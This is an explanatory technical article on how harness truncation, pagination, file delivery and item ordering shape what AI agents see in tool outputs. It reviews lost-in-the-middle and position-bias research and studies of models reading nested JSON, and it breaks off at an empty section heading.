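# How truncation, pagination and ordering of tool outputs affect what AI agents notice

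## How a tool result reaches an agent

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a database query or a terminal command. Their results range from a single number to a log of several hundred thousand characters, and an agent often works from only part of what a tool returned. Truncation removes text from a result that is too long. Pagination splits a result into pages and returns only the first until the agent asks for more. The order of items in a result can determine which ones truncation removes and how much weight the model gives to each.

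An agent sees only the text that another program passes to it. It has no equivalent of the scroll bar that shows a person how much of a log is left. If nothing in the text indicates a gap, a shortened result can look complete.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose that payments in an online shop have become slow, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent's model cannot inspect the shop's servers directly. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes tool use as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own" but writes a structured request, which other software carries out before returning the result. The program that manages this exchange is the harness, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines as the program around a language model that turns the model's replies into actions.

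The harness first sends the model a prompt with the engineer's question and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments, such as `list_services` with the region set to `eu`. The harness runs the tool, converts the result to text, shortens the text if it exceeds a limit, and adds it to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either calls another tool or writes an answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, explains that this loop can include hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model writes a message to the user.

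A tool result exists in two versions. The produced result is what the tool returned, and the delivered result is the text the model can read. These terms come from *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026), which models the harness as a five-stage pipeline. When the result is short, both versions hold the same information.

Converting a tool result to text puts its contents in a sequence, with a beginning and an end. Many tools return JSON, a format that stores data as named fields. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, allows a tool to return such data as a structured value, and its page *Tools* (2026) recommends that the tool also return the same data as a string. If a tool always writes its fields in the same order, the same field comes last on every call, however important it is to the task.

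The model reads this string as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including, as Bolin notes, its own output. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so a long result keeps taking up room after the model first reads it, which is partly why harnesses limit the size of results. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* compares an agent that receives a complete contact list to a person who looks up a name by reading an address book from the first page.

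### Three kinds of cut

Suppose `list_services` returns the listing below. The field `started` lists services that started in the past hour, `running` lists those that were already running, and `cpu` gives the percentage of processor time each service uses.

```
{"started":[{"app":"mail","cpu":4},{"app":"cart","cpu":6},{"app":"search","cpu":5}],
"running":[{"app":"pay","cpu":98},{"app":"login","cpu":3},{"app":"stock","cpu":2}]}
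```

The payment service, `pay`, is using 98% of its processor time, which explains the delay. Its record is the target item, which is the record, file or passage that holds what the task needs. The listing is 167 characters long, excluding the line break. Suppose the harness allows 80.

A prefix cut keeps the first N characters or tokens and drops the rest:

```
{"started":[{"app":"mail","cpu":4},{"app":"cart","cpu":6},{"app":"search","cpu":
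```

The cut removes the `running` list and its name, so nothing in the remaining text suggests that the list existed. The cut also falls in the middle of a record, which leaves invalid JSON that a program will fail to parse.

A head-and-tail cut keeps the beginning and the end and drops the middle:

```
{"started":[{"app":"mail","cpu":4},{"app ... ogin","cpu":3},{"app":"stock","cpu":2}]}
```

The record for `pay` is missing here as well. The cut also removed the heading of the list that contains `stock`, so `stock` misleadingly appears to have started in the past hour.

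A row-aware cut drops whole records, so that every field survives and the result still parses:

```
{"started":[{"app":"mail","cpu":4}],"running":[{"app":"pay","cpu":98}]}
```

This version takes up 71 characters and contains the answer, though partly by luck. If `pay` had been third in its list, the row-aware cut would have dropped it too. But the output would still have shown that a list of running services exists, and the model could have requested the rest.

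Position-based cuts are common. Sehgal and colleagues read the code of several agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses. One of them, langchain-core, has a cut that keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output. Another, smolagents, deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. *TurnCost* (2026) reports a much higher default limit of 100,000 characters per result for SWE-agent, a coding agent from academic research. A harness can also replace a result with a summary. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that typically reduces each result to between 50 and 200 characters. A summary selects by content, but the model still cannot see what the summary left out.

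When a tool limits how many items it returns, its sorting rule determines which ones are included. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes Glob, a file-search tool in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which sorts matching files by when they were last modified and returns at most 100. In a large project, whether a file appears in the results can therefore depend on its modification date. Glob marks a shortened list as truncated, which gives the agent a reason to narrow its search.

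### Pages and files

A harness or tool can also shorten what the model sees without discarding anything. Pagination splits a long result into pages and delivers each further page only on request. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) describes a version that uses a cursor, a string that marks a position in the results. The server, the program that offers the tools, sends one page along with the cursor in a `nextCursor` field. The client, the harness's side of the connection, sends the cursor back to get the next page. A response without `nextCursor` is the last page.

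The standard defines paging only for four kinds of listing, such as the list of available tools, and not for the results of tool calls. A tool that returns a thousand log entries has to define its own way of paging, usually through an argument such as a page number or an offset, and the next page arrives only if the model calls the tool again with a new value. For example, when a file exceeds the token limit, Claude Code's file reader returns the first page with a notice that the view is partial. The notice includes how much of the file the page covers and how to read more.

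With file delivery, the harness saves the long result to a file and gives the agent a preview, an index or a path instead of the text. The agent can then search the file or read parts of it. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026), a paper on agents that search large networks of linked facts, combines this with a head-and-tail view and states the rule as a formula. For a complete output *y* and a display threshold *B*, the model sees

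$$
\mathrm{view}(y)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } |y|\le B\\ \mathrm{head}(y)\,\|\,n\,\|\,\mathrm{tail}(y) & \text{if } |y|>B\end{cases}
$$

where |*y*| is the length of the output, the double bar joins pieces of text, and *n* is a notice with the full size of the output and the path of the saved file. The middle is missing from the view, but it is one call away.

Joshi notes that truncation is simple but loses the rest of the output, while saving the output to a file keeps all of it but leaves the model to fetch more. Each fetch uses a step and more tokens, and the agent must judge whether the unread part is worth fetching before seeing it. Information foraging theory studies this problem in people searching for information.

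A single harness may use both approaches. When a command succeeds in Claude Code and prints more than roughly 30,000 characters, the agent receives a short preview from the start and the path of a saved file. When a command fails and prints more than roughly 10,000 characters, the agent receives a head-and-tail excerpt and no path. Keeping the tail makes some sense, since a failed build often prints its error near the end, but the agent can recover the middle only by running something again. Claude Code also counts some harmless outcomes as failures, such as the comparison program `cmp` finding that two files differ.

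### Four ways to miss the same fact

The agent in the online shop could miss or misjudge the record for `pay` in four ways. The record is *not delivered* if the harness cut it from the result. It is *not opened* if it is on a later page or in a saved file that the agent never requests. It is *overlooked* if it is in the context window but the model does not use it. It is *weighted by position* if the model uses it but favours or discounts it because of where it appears.

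Overlooking and weighting by position are harder to separate from each other than from the rest. Both can result from position bias, a change in a model's answer or choice caused only by where an item appears in the input. In the form called lost in the middle, a model uses material in the middle of a long input less than material at either end, and may overlook it completely. If the agent instead lists three suspect services and puts `pay` last because `pay` came last in the listing, it has weighted the record by position. A transcript does not show which lines the model used, so researchers have to infer this by moving the item and running the task again.

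Most evaluations of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks in which the final answer is correct, which does not distinguish the four cases. The engineer would get the same wrong answer, that the search service is to blame, whether the harness had deleted the record or the model had ignored it. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the record reached the model, since the agent may have found the overloaded service through a different tool after the record was dropped from the listing.

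Records that the harness did not deliver need a different remedy from records that the model overlooked. Better truncation helps only with the first kind. A remedy can also turn one failure into another. If a developer raises the limit on results and accuracy stays at 60%, the limit may never have been the problem, or the missing records may now arrive inside a much longer text, where the model overlooks them.

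The final answer alone is not enough to tell the cases apart. Comparing the result the tool produced with the one the agent received shows what the harness removed. Sehgal and colleagues point out that an ordinary run log cannot show this, because it contains only the delivered version. The list of later tool calls shows which pages and files the agent opened. If the target item was in the delivered text and the answer omits it, the model overlooked it. To detect weighting by position, researchers must change only the order of the items.

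The first two failures happen before text reaches the context window, so a large window does not prevent them. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a window of one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code by default limits the output of an MCP tool to 25,000 tokens, one fortieth of that window. If a developer switched to a model with a window ten times as large but did not change the harness, it would still cut the same text and leave the same files unopened. A larger window does let the developer raise the limit, but the model then receives more text, which costs more and gives it more to overlook. Anthropic's *Context windows* treats the choice of what goes into the window as just as important as the space available.

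Researchers have tested two of these problems on text already in the context window. In 2023 they moved a relevant document to different positions in a long input, and in later tests they asked models to find values in nested JSON. Other experiments concern material that may never enter the context window: records that a harness cuts from an agent's view of Linux kernel traces, further pages that coding agents have to request, and long reports from the chemistry simulator PHREEQC that a harness saves to files. Two more experiments concern lists. One changed the first search result that an agent reads, and the other rearranged the products on a shopping page to see what the agent buys.

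## Lost in the middle: the 2023 experiment and where the effect stands in 2026

A model can fail to use a record that is in its context window. The best-known evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models a question and a set of documents and changed only the position of the document with the answer. The models weren't acting as agents; they received all the text in one prompt and answered in one reply, so any change in accuracy had to come from how they used text they already had.

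### One useful document among twenty

The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. For each question, they found a Wikipedia passage with the answer and mixed it with 9, 19 or 29 passages without it. A search system picked these extra passages, called distractors, because they matched the question well. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, and prompts with 20 passages averaged just under 3,000 tokens. A reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

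The table shows percentage accuracy with 20 documents, by the position of the document that contains the answer. The last two columns are baselines.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents | Answer document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
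| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling 22 percentage points as the answer moved from the first document to the tenth, then partly recovering as it moved towards the end. When the answer was in the tenth or fifteenth document, the model did slightly worse than when it had no documents and had to answer from memory.

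The paper's well-known drop of more than 20 points comes from this one model. Claude-1.3 scored only 4.2 points lower at its worst position than at its best. LongChat-13B did well when the answer was at the start, but its score barely recovered when the answer was at the end.

A larger context window did not help. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored within 0.3 points of the 4,000-token version at every position.

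The U-shape remained when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. They ran this test because the models might have learned that search results usually come in order of relevance, which would make it sensible to rely on the top ones. Shuffling lowered accuracy slightly when the answer was at the very start and raised it slightly at other positions. The U-shape also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although every model then scored higher.

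"Lost in the Middle" also tested models on ordinary search results, which might contain the answer several times or not at all. Going from 20 documents to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. Returning more results from a tool therefore makes the input much longer for a small gain in accuracy, at least with models of that generation.

### Looking up a value by its key

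To answer a question from documents, a model must both find the relevant passage and understand it. Liu and colleagues tested retrieval alone with a simpler task. They gave the model a JSON object of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs, in which every key and value was a long random identifier, and asked for the value of one key. The largest object took up about 15,000 tokens.

Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length. With 300 key-value pairs, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position, although the task requires only an exact text match. When the requested pair was near the start, LongChat-13B tended to write code for looking up the key instead of giving the value.

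Putting the key before the data as well as after it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy to 100% with 300 pairs. These models process text from left to right, and the internal representation of each word can draw only on what came earlier. If the key comes only at the end, the model has already processed all 300 pairs when it reaches the key, but if the key also comes first, the model can compare each pair with it. The same change made little difference to the document task, perhaps because judging which of 20 similar passages answers a question takes more than matching a string.

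### Why the two ends have an advantage

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates every token's internal state with a weighted average of token states. Causal masking limits that average to the token itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next word from the last token's state, so an earlier token's influence on the prediction depends on how much it contributes to that state.

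Suppose each token in a four-token input attends equally to itself and every earlier token, as it roughly does before training. After one layer, the last token's state is an average of all four tokens, with 25% from each. In the next layer, the last token averages the states of all four tokens. The first token contributes to all four states and the fourth token to only one, so the first token's share rises to 52% and the fourth token's falls to 6%. More layers strengthen this advantage for early tokens.

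A residual connection has the opposite effect. It adds a token's previous state to each layer's output, so part of the last token's information passes through the layers without being averaged. If half of each new state comes from the previous state and half from attention, the last token contributes the most to its own final state and the middle tokens contribute the least.

| Share of the last token's final state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
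|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works this out for any number of layers and tokens. Let *M* be the matrix of equal averages, *I* the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, and α the share of each update that comes from attention. One layer is then

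$$
N=(1-\alpha)\,I+\alpha M,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}1/i & \text{if } j\le i\\ 0 & \text{if } j>i\end{cases}
$$

and the last row of $N^H$ gives every token's influence on the last one after *H* layers. In a long text without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position *x*, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, approaches

$$
\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}
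$$

The logarithm grows without limit towards the start and falls to zero at the end. In a deep network, the factorial makes the values in between extremely small. Residual connections add a spike at the last token and raise the middle values somewhat, because information can skip some layers and pass through attention in others.

Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by measuring how strongly a small change at each input position affected the final state. Influence was already U-shaped before any training, and the measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one. Switching off the positional encoding, which gives the model information about word order, made almost no difference.

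Positional encoding can matter in trained models. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove that an encoding that favours nearby tokens adds to the advantage of late positions. They also estimate the balance between attention and residual connections in each layer of a real model. An earlier theory left out residual connections and predicted that all influence would collapse onto the first token as layers were added. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 with the new calculation, compared with 0.62 under the earlier theory. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not claim that every transformer must have a U-shaped curve, because the result depends on how strong each force is.

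Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, investigate whether the effect arises from what models learn to do. People who memorise a list also recall its beginning and end best, and some psychologists consider this a reasonable adaptation to the demands on memory. The researchers trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, which requires long-term recall of every position equally. Another was to repeat only the last one to seven items, which rewards short-term recall.

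Models trained on the whole-list task usually began recalling from the start of the list, while those trained on the short task did best on items near the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together developed the U-shaped accuracy curve. Training on ordinary text plausibly involves a similar mixture, because the next word usually depends on the last few sentences and occasionally on something much earlier.

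Architecture still played a part in these experiments. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, learned the whole-list task without an advantage for early items. Salvatore and colleagues also disabled attention layers that contained attention sinks, early tokens that absorb a large share of attention whatever their content. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, this removed the advantage for early items and lowered recall across the whole list, but short-term recall hardly changed.

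### Whether training can remove the bias

Chowdhury argues that standard training leaves the U-shape in place. In a fully trained Qwen2 model, influence at the peak was about 1,000 times that at the lowest point, compared with about 100 times before training. Training adjusts a network according to how much each part of the input affects its output, so positions with little influence produce weak signals for learning to use them. Chowdhury leaves open whether training aimed at the middle could overcome this.

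Experiments by Salvatore and colleagues suggest that it could, at least on a small scale. Their models had causal masks and residual connections, yet those trained only on the whole-list task recalled items from every position almost perfectly. A Llama model with about a billion parameters was nearly perfect even on the combined task, and it favored the two ends of the list only in which items it recalled first.

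These findings are compatible because influence and accuracy are different quantities. A token in the middle may have little effect on the output on average and still determine the answer to a question about it. Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that the influence measure predicts whether a model will retrieve a fact. The architecture gives models a starting tendency, and how often that tendency causes wrong answers depends on training. But a list of 64 nouns is a far easier test than a long log, so near-perfect recall on it is weak evidence about agents.

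Liu and colleagues found that additional training on instructions and human feedback halved the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from about 20 points to 10, but barely changed it in the 70-billion-parameter version. Neither kind of training was aimed at reducing the effect of position.

*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) tested how training data affects position bias in retrievers, the models that select documents for another model to read. It compared retrievers trained on examples with answers spread evenly through the text to retrievers trained on skewed examples, while keeping the answering model the same. An index of how much the final answers depended on position was 77–84% lower with balanced training than with the worst skewed training. This shows that training data can create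 or remove much of the position bias in retrievers, but the study did not test whether the same is true of the models that answer from the documents.

### Smaller gaps in 2026

Li, Li and colleagues repeated the document experiment with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). They again used 20 documents, put the target at position 0, 4, 9, 14 or 19, and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions when run without extended reasoning.

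| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did better at the two ends than in the middle, but the differences were small. Larger models generally had smaller gaps between their best and worst positions, with exceptions such as DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. With 500 questions per position, GPT-5.2's gap in English amounts to about ten questions. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions.

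The fall from 22 points to 2.1 is only partly due to better models. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, and these are easier to rule out than the 2023 distractors, which were the closest wrong matches a search system could find. The 22-point figure is also the most extreme in the 2023 table, and Claude-1.3's gap of 4.2 points was already within the range of the 2026 results.

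Thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, had even flatter curves. Li and colleagues tested two of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias. They plot the document results as curves but give no figures for the gaps.

To see what reasoning had changed, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 25 of them, the version without thinking failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In 18 it cited documents but left out the most relevant one, and in the other 22 the reason was unclear. Part of the benefit may therefore come from comparing documents more carefully, which helps wherever the target document appears.

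Even brief reasoning can narrow the gap. Li and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer among the four options. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English from 15.3 points to 5.1. But with the same instruction, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points on English questions and 20.8 on Chinese ones, so a small gap on one task or in one language doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

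### Longer inputs and near-duplicates

In their 2023 prompts, Liu and colleagues normally put the question after the documents, but an agent receives its task before the tool results. The model can therefore relate each record to the task while processing that record. This order is close to the arrangement that solved the key lookup. The newest result is also at the end of the input, a favoured position, but it moves towards the middle as later calls add text.

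The conversation can also grow far beyond 3,000 tokens. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a few sentences, such as a comparison of three people's ages, at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. The total length ranged from 6% to 100% of each model's window.

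The dip in the middle was strongest in inputs that filled up to half the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy for facts at the beginning fell to or below the level for the middle, while accuracy for facts at the end held up. When inputs nearly filled the window, the models did better the closer a fact was to the end. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, found a similar pattern in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, where models favoured the latest text and often did better on the middle than on the start.

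Veseli and colleagues did not test a window of one million tokens, but if the halfway rule holds there too, the shift would begin at around 500,000. A single result at Claude Code's default limit fills only a small part of such a window, so an agent could make many calls before its earliest results lost their advantage. Some harnesses also alter the context before the window is full. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that models have traditionally used compaction, which replaces earlier work with a summary, and introduces a new way for its coding agent to preserve and retrieve older material.

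Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a simple lookup of one fact the question depended on. When a model got the lookup right, it answered 72–82% of the reasoning questions correctly, depending on the model. When it got the lookup wrong, it answered 35–52% correctly, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Position also mattered much less after a successful lookup. An agent's faulty diagnosis may look like poor reasoning when the model has failed to find a line in the log.

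Tool results also contain many items that resemble the target. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds search results to a prompt. For more than 60% of queries, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage. Position bias had only a marginal effect on accuracy, because search engines rank both correct and misleading passages highly and a favoured position increases the effect of either. Arranging passages to suit a model's preferred positions worked no better than shuffling them. This weakens Liu and colleagues' suggestion to move relevant documents towards the start, because a system that cannot distinguish relevant passages from misleading ones will move both.

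The MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) benchmark tests whether a model can tell near-duplicates apart. As LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes it, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the same request occurs several times, and has to retrieve one particular instance. The hardest version in common use has eight instances, known as needles. An agent has a similar task when it needs one entry from a log in which hundreds of lines differ only in a timestamp or an identifier.

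Scores on the eight-needle version rose quickly during 2026. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at one million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on inputs between 512,000 and one million. Later in the year, the programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in the same range as GPT-5.4 and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. An average of 96.3% allows only limited position bias. If the needles were spread evenly and every lost point came from one fifth of the positions, the score there would still be about 81%.

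High scores on such tests are less informative about tasks where a question and its answer share few words. Chroma's *Context Rot* evaluated 18 models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. It also criticized the standard needle test, which hides one known sentence in unrelated text, for mostly rewarding what Chroma calls direct lexical matching, or finding the same words again. Chroma has a commercial interest in shorter inputs because it sells a search database for AI applications, but its criticism of the test applies regardless.

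MRCR requires a model to tell similar passages apart, but its questions still name the request they refer to. The engineer in the online shop asks why payments are slow, and the record that explains it reads `{"app":"pay","cpu":98}`. A search for "slow" would not find this record, so the model must recognise that a processor at 98% can cause a delay.

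## Nested JSON: finding values in API responses

The record for `pay` is flat, with each value directly after its field name. Many tools get their data from an API, an interface that programs use to request data from each other. API responses often contain records inside other records, so a model must find a value and also work out which record it belongs to.

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested this step on its own with 15 models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote 1,298 questions about real responses from six API endpoints, which covered hotels, hotel rooms, rental cars, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. The average response length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters across the endpoints. The questions came from 50 templates and 40% of them were about hotel rooms, so they varied less than their number suggests. They also left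 out responses too long for a window of 65,000 tokens, about a fifth of those collected. The longest filings response had almost five million characters.

### Three kinds of question

Suppose a monitoring tool in the online shop returns this response:

```
{"services":[
  {"app":"pay","host":{"region":"eu","cpu":98}},
  {"app":"cart","host":{"region":"eu","cpu":6}},
  {"app":"mail","host":{"region":"us","cpu":4}}]}
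```

An extraction question asks for one value, such as the processor use of `pay` (98). A filtering question asks for every record that meets a condition, such as the services running in `eu` (`pay` and `cart`). An aggregation question asks for a value calculated from several records, such as the average processor use (36).

The dataset has 580 extraction, 394 filtering and 324 aggregation questions. Extraction questions depend on one target item. Filtering and aggregation questions can depend on every record in the list, so a single oversight makes the answer wrong.

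### Reading the response or writing code

Kate and colleagues compared two methods. In the first, the model read the JSON and wrote the answer. In the second, it wrote a Python function, which the researchers then ran on the response. For the average above, the central line of such a function could be:

```
sum(s["host"]["cpu"] for s in data["services"]) / len(data["services"])
```

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the correct one, ignoring small differences such as capitalization. The third row for each model shows results with an added schema, which describes the fields and their data types.

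| Model | Method | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reading | 94.8 | 41.9 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
| | Code | 65.3 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 62.4 |
| | Code with schema | 78.8 | 64.2 | 78.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | Reading | 91.4 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| | Code | 72.6 | 63.7 | 74.1 | 70.3 |
| | Code with schema | 79.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 75.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Reading | 30.9 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 28.4 |
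| | Code | 78.3 | 60.4 | 88.6 | 75.4 |
| | Code with schema | 86.4 | 67.5 | 96.6 | 83.2 |

Without a schema, 14 of the 15 models did better at filtering with code than by reading, and 13 did better at aggregation. A program applies the same test to every record and makes no arithmetic mistakes, however long the list is. A model that reads the list can skip a record. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a model that listed every row of a table except one.

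Ten of the 15 models did better at extraction when they read the JSON directly than when they wrote code. A model that reads the JSON only has to copy a value, whereas a program needs the exact path to it and the right data type. When GPT-4o switched from reading to code, with a schema in both cases, 14% of the extraction questions went from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Of the aggregation questions, 2% went from right to wrong and 40% from wrong to right. GPT-4o's programs almost never crashed, so most of its mistakes were plausible values from programs that ran normally.

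An agent could choose a method to suit the type of question. DeepSeek-V3 recognised the type correctly 80% of the time, the best result among four models.

The scoring exaggerates the advantage of code because it penalises any extra text around a correct answer. GPT-oss-120b's score of zero on filtering probably reflects the form of its replies more than its ability to read. Kate and colleagues also used a lenient measure, which accepts a reply if the correct answer appears anywhere in it. On that measure, reading beat code for 6 of the 15 models on filtering and 5 on aggregation. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, those numbers rose to 8 and 10. The lenient measure can also accept wrong answers, since a long reply can contain a number such as 3 by chance. But much of the advantage of code seems to come from strict scoring and from prompts that asked for only the answer.

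Newer models still benefit from running a query. In *MongoBench*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave four models small collections of JSON documents, averaging about eight documents each, and a filter for the MongoDB database. The models had to identify every document the filter would match.

| Model | Reading | Running the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 100% |
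| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 92.1% |

These collections were far too short for anything to get lost in the middle. The questions were designed to test MongoDB's least intuitive rules, such as the rule that no value counts as greater than null, the marker for a missing value. Many errors therefore came from not knowing a rule, and giving Gemini a one-page list of rules raised its reading score to 95.3%.

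Gemini's lower score with the tool has a different cause. On 28% of the questions, it never ran the filter in its original form, and it got about 22 of those questions wrong in each run. In one case, it put extra quotation marks around a field name, so the database searched for a field that did not exist and correctly returned nothing. An agent could easily take that empty result to mean no documents matched.

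### What the model needs in order to write code

For the shop's response, a schema would state that `services` is a list and that each item has a `host` containing a number called `cpu`. Adding a schema raised the accuracy of the models' code by about six points on average. The small model Granite 3.3 gained the most, almost 13 points, and only Devstral gained nothing. When models read the response directly, six scored higher with a schema and nine scored lower. The response already showed the fields, so the schema mostly added more text to process.

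A schema may leave out how values are written. Kate and colleagues give the example of a schema that lists a price only as text, although every value begins with "USD". A program that treats the price as a number will fail unless it first removes "USD".

They therefore tried a condensed response, which keeps one item from each list. In the shop example, only the record for `pay` would remain, which is enough to show the model how the data is arranged. The program would then run on the complete response, with all three services. Models wrote the most accurate code when they were given both the full response and the schema. Accuracy was second highest with the condensed version and lowest with the schema alone.

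With this method, a model can miss records in a long response, or never receive them, and still write a program that counts them correctly. It also saves space in the context window, because only the program's answer has to enter the conversation. But the harness must store the full result where the program can read it, because JSON that has been cut off partway will probably not parse.

### Length and position

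To test the effect of length, Kate and colleagues combined records into responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, which the models read directly. They report that accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral-large as responses grew. To test the effect of position, they kept the length at 80,000 tokens and moved the target record from first to eighth place. The variation in accuracy ranged from 5% for GPT-4o to 75% for Mistral-large.

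These are relative changes, not percentage points. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group at IBM, reports the same percentages and gives the underlying accuracies. The table shows each model's highest and lowest accuracy in the two tests.

| Model | Highest, by length | Lowest, by length | Highest, by position | Lowest, by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
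| GPT-4o | 69% | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 57% | 39% | 47% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74% | 35% | 43% | 35% |
| Mistral-large | 72% | 6% | 26% | 6% |

GPT-4o lost 5 points in the length test, while Mistral-large lost 66. In the position test, GPT-4o's scores varied by 4 points and Mistral-large's by 20. Every model did better with the target record in eighth place than in first.

The length test mixes the effect of length with the effect of distance. The target record was always first and the question came after the response, so a longer response also put more text between the two. The position test gives a rough idea of how much that distance matters. Even with the record in the best of the eight places, Mistral-large scored only 26%, 46 points below its best score in the length test, so position among the first eight records explains only part of its decline. The model might have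 done better on records near the end, since eight records may fill only a small part of 80,000 tokens.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, isolated position more cleanly. They asked three models to find every row with an error that could affect the answer to a question. Between runs they changed only the order of the rows. Moving the faulty rows from the front of the table to the back raised the share of runs in which the model found all of them:

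| Model | Faulty rows at the front | Faulty rows at the back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% |

Spreading the faulty rows out while keeping their average position constant lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 points. Moving the rows to the back still helped when the models could inspect the table with Python, but by less.

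Zhang and colleagues used flat tables, but as in the earlier JSON results, models did better on later records. Liu and colleagues (2023) instead found that performance peaked at both the start and the end of the input. The advantage for later records may be weaker in agents, which usually know the question before they see the data.

*TableRouter* (2026) describes a system that selects evidence from a table based on the question, instead of reading the whole table. On tables with more than 100,000 rows, it answered 47–61% of questions correctly, depending on the model, compared with 26–33% for the best of six simpler methods.

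### Nesting depth

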